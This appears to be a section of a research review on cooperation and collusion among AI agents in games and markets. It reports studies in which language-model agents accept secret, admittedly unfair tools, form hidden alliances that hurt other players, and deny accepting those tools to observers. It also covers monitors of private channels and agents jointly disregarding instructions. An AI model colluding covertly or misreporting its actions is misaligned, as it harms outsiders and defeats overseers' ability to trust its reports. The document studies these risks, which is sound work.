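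Separating the sellers is one possible remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze learners' strategies and paired them with learners from other training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Each learner had adapted to one particular partner and had no cooperative strategy that worked with others. But Calvano and colleagues let their re-paired learners keep learning. Profits fell from 85% to about 20% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. New pairings would therefore protect customers only for a while, unless the sellers changed partners faster than they could learn.

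### Offering language models a secret advantage

Language models can also collude in markets. Recent work includes studies of collusive pricing (Fish and colleagues, 2024), dividing up markets (Lin and colleagues, 2024), and double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) cite all three but study the earlier decision of whether an agent accepts the means to collude when it is free to refuse.

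The study used two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge moves closer to elimination. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. They can also "zap" a neighbour, who then cannot move for five steps.

The researchers offered an agent one of two tools, either a private channel to one other player or a set of private hints, such as never to challenge that player. The standard offer said that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner accepted too.

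Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged that the tool was unfair and accepted it anyway. The other two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness but still presented access as private and exclusive, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it 100% of the time.

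Four newer models also depended on the wording. The table shows how often they accepted each tool in Liar's Bar.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz count every acceptance as undesirable. That seems harsh for the neutral offers, because the models were playing a game of deception and could have assumed the tool was part of the rules. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the channel every time under the standard wording and never when the offer no longer came from the game's designer. Accepting the standard offer is stronger evidence of undesirable behavior, since that offer stated outright that others would suffer. Refusals are also hard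 to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused even a fair tool that was open to every player, so its refusals may reflect a general tendency to reject such offers.

The choice of partner also limited collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but in 97% of cases it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to join it. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

The researchers also asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. When an observer could see only the model's public report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the private channel or hints, the two GPT models sometimes did, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Denials almost disappeared when the models were told that the observer could check the record. Because the agents' accounts are unreliable, an investigator would need the system's own logs.

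### What the secret tools did to the other players

Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) play both games with and without the tools. In Liar's Bar, agents with the private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% in games without any tool. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game. The agents revealed their cards in nearly 80% of their private messages and promised not to challenge each other in 74%.

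Those promises are cooperation in the ordinary sense, because each partner gave up chances to catch the other bluffing and gained protection for its own bluffs. A researcher who looked only at the two partners would see a successful relationship.

In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning and zapping once either tool was active, and their scores levelled off while the partners continued to earn. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, equality fell from 0.94 without tools to 0.67 with the channel and 0.79 with the hints. The hints partly told the agents what to do, so the channel results are better evidence of what the agents choose to do together. All the results come from small models and three random seeds per condition.

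### Talking about collusion without profiting from it

The players in Liar's Bar compete by design. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents shared goals, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. They then opened a private channel between two of the agents without suggesting that the pair collude.

The researchers measured talk and action separately. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, the researchers calculated how much reward each agent missed by not making its best choice, given what the others did. The pair had an advantage if its members missed less reward than the other agents.

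Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating for talk by an average of 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as would be expected by chance. When Nakamura and colleagues instead told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage increased in 15 models.

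The rating may also overstate how sinister the extra talk was. In one message from a pair not instructed to collude, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and proposed that the two avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

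One model, GPT-4.1 mini, may have acted on its private conversations. In a larger test with 50 seeds, the private channel gave it a statistically significant advantage. But the researchers had picked this model because of its large effect in the first test, which makes a chance result more likely.

Holding a position of power helped colluders more than talking did. In the hospital task, pairs told to pursue their own aims succeeded more reliably when one member controlled the shared supplies.

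### What designers would need to measure

Longer memory lets an agent reward a reliable partner, but it also lets a seller respond when a rival undercuts its price. A private channel can help agents avoid duplicating work, or it can protect a partner's bluffs. Keeping the same partners helped models cooperate in Tewolde and colleagues' tests and helped sellers keep prices high in Calvano and colleagues' study. Keeping the same partners may also weaken human control, since Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) find that paired agents can come to disregard instructions together over repeated tasks.

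The usual safeguards against collusion can also disrupt useful cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues tried a monitor that read the private channel and posted suspicious exchanges where every agent could see them. Among pairs instructed to collude, it cut the average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor had instructions to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not anyone else lost by it. Frequent changes of partner also discourage useful cooperation, because agents that rarely meet again have less reason to treat each other well.

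A designer cannot judge from the cooperation rate alone whether a safeguard is worth its drawbacks, because by that measure two sellers that hold their prices at 1.925 are a complete success. The designer would also have to record what happens to those outside the agreement, such as the price customers pay, the share who stop buying, or the rewards of players outside the alliance. If agents cooperate more and nobody outside loses, the cooperation is probably worth protecting. In the sellers' market, however, the price is 31% higher and about a fifth fewer customers buy anything.

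## How far do these games predict what deployed agents will do?

In November 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argued that toy games with current language models are weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, gave four reasons.

One limitation of these games is that they are too simple. An experimenter can easily tell cooperation from defection in a prisoner's dilemma, but real situations rarely come with a list of moves and payoffs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant is in a social dilemma, but it could not learn this from its instructions. More complicated simulations are harder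 to interpret, because a model that fails through poor reasoning may look uncooperative.

Models respond to details of wording that have nothing to do with the payoffs, and their training data probably included discussions of the classic games. Current models are also not very strategic. If a model cooperates because it hasn't worked out how to gain by defecting, its more capable successors may defect. Models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and these games look very little like the work that agents do now.

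The Foundation proposes to study specific properties of agents instead, such as whether an agent keeps promises when doing so is against its interests, how well it judges whom to trust, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks, and separately study how it affects what happens when agents interact. One study of such effects found that agents managed shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The Foundation acknowledges that its approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties and whether they have overlooked an important one.

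### What a controlled game can show

In a game, researchers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed, which they can't do with records of deployed agents. Suppose a company finds that its agents cooperate more with partners they have dealt with for longer. The longer record might make the agents more cooperative, or the agents might drop bad partners early, so that only good relationships produce long records. In the second case, the company could see the same pattern even if reading a long record made its agents less cooperative. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the length of the record themselves.

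*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also notes that correlational measures can exaggerate how much messages matter between reinforcement learners that communicate. It is better to change the messages and see whether the listener acts differently.

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts part of this reply. It considers simulations useful for testing hypotheses, such as whether agents with certain properties interact as predicted, but objects to basing evaluations of agents on them. Measuring a property may also require a game. For example, Piche and colleagues measured exploitability, which is on the Foundation's list, by training a new learner to exploit their model.

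A game can provide evidence that a longer record of past rounds lowers a particular model's cooperation under particular conditions. It provides much weaker evidence that the model will cooperate once a company deploys it. Even the narrower finding is useful only if it still holds after small changes to the experiment.

### Recognising the game

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may repeat a textbook answer instead of responding to its partner. Researchers often try to prevent this by disguising the game. Gao and Raffo left the game's name and the story about prisoners out of their prompts. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues called the moves GREEN and BROWN in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026). A model might still recognise the game from its payoffs.

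One comparison suggests that recognition may matter less than the choice of model. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compared "blinded" and "unblinded" prompts in two versions of a centipede game with different endings. In this game, players take turns either to stop the game and take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Behaviour varied more between models than between prompts or versions. Only GPT-5.1 was clearly more cooperative, and it always passed in one version. The result may not hold for the prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game.

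### Rewriting the same instructions

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that a prompt's formatting can greatly change how much models cooperate. They told models to be strategic and maximise their payoff, writing this instruction as prose, a bullet list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the bullet list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

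Games against a program that always cooperated suggest how the gap became so large. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with this program earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the prose, the largest difference possible, so it must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the prose. With the bullet list it earned 1.46 points a round less than with the table, so it defected in about 27% of rounds. Yet when both players had the bullet list, they defected in at least 76% of rounds. Most likely, each copy responded to the other's occasional defections by defecting more often itself.

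Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation. But changing how the prompt presented the record of past rounds mostly shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. This is mildly reassuring for the studies of memory, although Ye and colleagues changed the record's format, not its length.

The names of the moves may also affect what an agent does, since the model Liu and colleagues trained may have partly learned to favour one label. But GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues relabelled its options.

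### Playing against a copy

Many of the experiments pair a model with copies of itself. To test the effect of knowing that a partner is similar, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the two players were. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all above that.

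Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Call this probability b, and use the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from earlier sections. If the other player always defects when it doesn't match you, you earn 2b on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so you should cooperate when b is above 1/2. If it instead makes the opposite choice in those cases, defecting earns b + 3(1 − b), so you should cooperate only when b is above 3/4. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

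Experiments with copies may therefore overstate how well agents cooperate with strangers, if the models know or guess that they face a copy. Models can also misjudge how similar a partner is. When Kundu and colleagues let models judge similarity from a partner's written reasoning, they systematically rated other models as very similar to themselves. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to similarity scores that were random noise.

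Copies also share habits that a different partner may not have. In Huynh and colleagues' study, for example, a group of Gemini copies usually failed once a Qwen model replaced one of them. But pairing copies is realistic for some purposes. Kundu and colleagues point out that interacting agents already often run on the same model family, partly because users choose from a few leading models.

### Few runs and older models

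Kundu and colleagues took ten samples of each decision. If a model cooperates in seven of ten samples, its true cooperation rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Results from repeated games can vary even more, because one early defection may determine how the rest of the run goes. Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

More runs make an estimate more precise, but only for the prompt tested. Ye and colleagues ran each condition 30 times, so their 76-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a researcher who had run only one of the formats 30 times would have had a fairly precise estimate and no sign that it depended on the formatting.

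Results from older models can also be misleading. In the single-round game without a similarity score, Kundu and colleagues found that the newer models defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, from 2024, did not. Tewolde and colleagues found the same split. Vaccaro and colleagues ran their whole negotiation competition on GPT-4o mini, a small model from the same year. More capable models may also reason differently about their partners. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to treating a similar player's choice as linked to their own.

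### Comparisons with people

If models played like people, researchers could use what they know about human cooperation to predict what agents will do. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested whether models do play like people by repeating a large human experiment with nine open models. The original experiment used two networks of about 600 people each. Every player had several neighbours and chose one move for all of them in each round. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated and 10 for defecting against a cooperator. A player earned nothing from a neighbour who defected, whichever move the player chose, so defection was only weakly dominant (P = S).

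The models' cooperation rates differed widely. For their main analysis, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose the model whose average was closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. The table shows the average cooperation rate and the standard deviation between players, both in percent. Each player had four neighbours in the grid and between 2 and 16 in the uneven network.

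| Setting | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8 | 17.0 | 29.1 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, same neighbours | 40.5 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 8.9 |

The average cooperation rates of the Llama agents and the people are within 10 points of each other, but the agents varied much less than the people did in three of the four settings. In at least two settings, imaginary players who each cooperated at random at the average human rate matched the spread among people better than the Llama agents did.

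The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, and their response depended on whether they had cooperated themselves. The agents often reacted more sharply to the number of cooperating neighbours. On the grid with fixed neighbours, their response after defecting was the opposite of people's. After cooperating, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced this difference to about 26 points.

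Deployed agents don't need to resemble people to be safe, but the same problem arises whenever someone predicts behaviour from a group average. In one population, every agent might cooperate half of the time, while in another, half of the agents might always cooperate and the rest always defect. Both populations would have a cooperation rate of 50%, but being able to choose partners would help agents only in the second.

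An average over several models can be misleading in a similar way. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó with six models. Players knew either the chance of another round (δ) or the exact number of rounds. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the grim-trigger threshold for δ is about 0.54. These are the cooperation rates in percent:

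| What players knew | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 9 | 33 | 100 | 3 |
| δ = 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 100 | 9 |
| δ = 0.75 | 38 | 38 | 99 | 4 |
| Exactly 1 round | 10 | 16 | 38 | 0 |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10 | 21 | 25 | 3 |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21 | 24 | 31 | 3 |

When δ was 0.75, people and models cooperated at almost the same average rate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always cooperated and o1 almost never did. People cooperated more when δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, crossing the threshold, but none of the six models' cooperation rates rose by even one percentage point.

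The table shows another example of sensitivity to wording. A game with δ = 0 lasts one round, so the first and fourth rows describe the same game. People cooperated about equally often in both, but the models' average cooperation rate was twice as high when the prompt stated a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Zheng and colleagues think that mentioning future rounds may itself prompt models to cooperate.

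### From games to realistic tasks

The most direct way to find out whether games predict behaviour is to test the same models in games and in realistic work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that behaviour in games predicts how well teams of models perform in scientific work. According to the paper, earlier studies of models in cooperation games had not tested the same models in both settings.

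This evidence is encouraging but limited. A correlation between models could arise because more capable models do better at both, so a convincing test would compare models of similar ability. Agents on a research team also share a goal, whereas the agents of competing companies may gain from each other's losses.

Other findings give reason to doubt that these games predict what deployed agents will do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash usually avoided a clash in short Chicken scenarios but never made a concession in Payne's crisis simulation, so behaviour does not always carry over even from one simulation to another. In Nakamura and colleagues' workplace tasks, agents with a private channel talked more like colluders, but there was no clear sign that they acted on that talk.

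The evidence that these games predict how deployed agents will behave is weak. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. In such a study, researchers could use games to predict which models will cooperate, publish the predictions before the agents are deployed, and check them against the agents' logs.

### Which risks the games cover

Even if the games predicted behaviour well, they would cover only some of the ways groups of agents can cause harm. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: collusion, miscoordination and conflict. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up with a result that could have been better for some without being worse for any.

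| Failure | What the games have tested | What they have mostly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Social dilemmas, extortion, simulated crises | Threats that involve hacking or private information |
| Miscoordination | Choosing matching options | Working out which agent caused a bad result, or acting too fast to communicate |
| Collusion | Price setting, secret alliances | Messages hidden in innocent text, or collusion between an AI system and the one that monitors it |

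The games are most useful for studying conflict, since social dilemmas are one of its basic forms. More detailed simulations test the same problem with resources that can run out. Hammond and colleagues describe one in which 15 models managed a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures, and the experiments described earlier address some of them. Contracts and mediators help with commitment and trust problems, and simulations in which users switch to higher-earning models show the effect of selection pressures. A few games involve private information, and learners that adapt to each other can produce unstable dynamics, another factor on the list.

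The games are much less useful for predicting the other three factors. *Network effects* include errors that spread from one agent to the next, and failures that strike many agents at once because they share a model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studies social dilemmas in much larger groups than most of the experiments described here, but agents that can only cooperate or defect can't pass on a false report, however large the group. *Emergent agency* means that a group develops abilities or goals that no member has alone. *Multi-agent security* covers attacks by many agents working together, and break-ins that spread from one compromised agent to others. Some of these harms don't depend on whether the agents are inclined to cooperate, because they come from incompetence or from weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.
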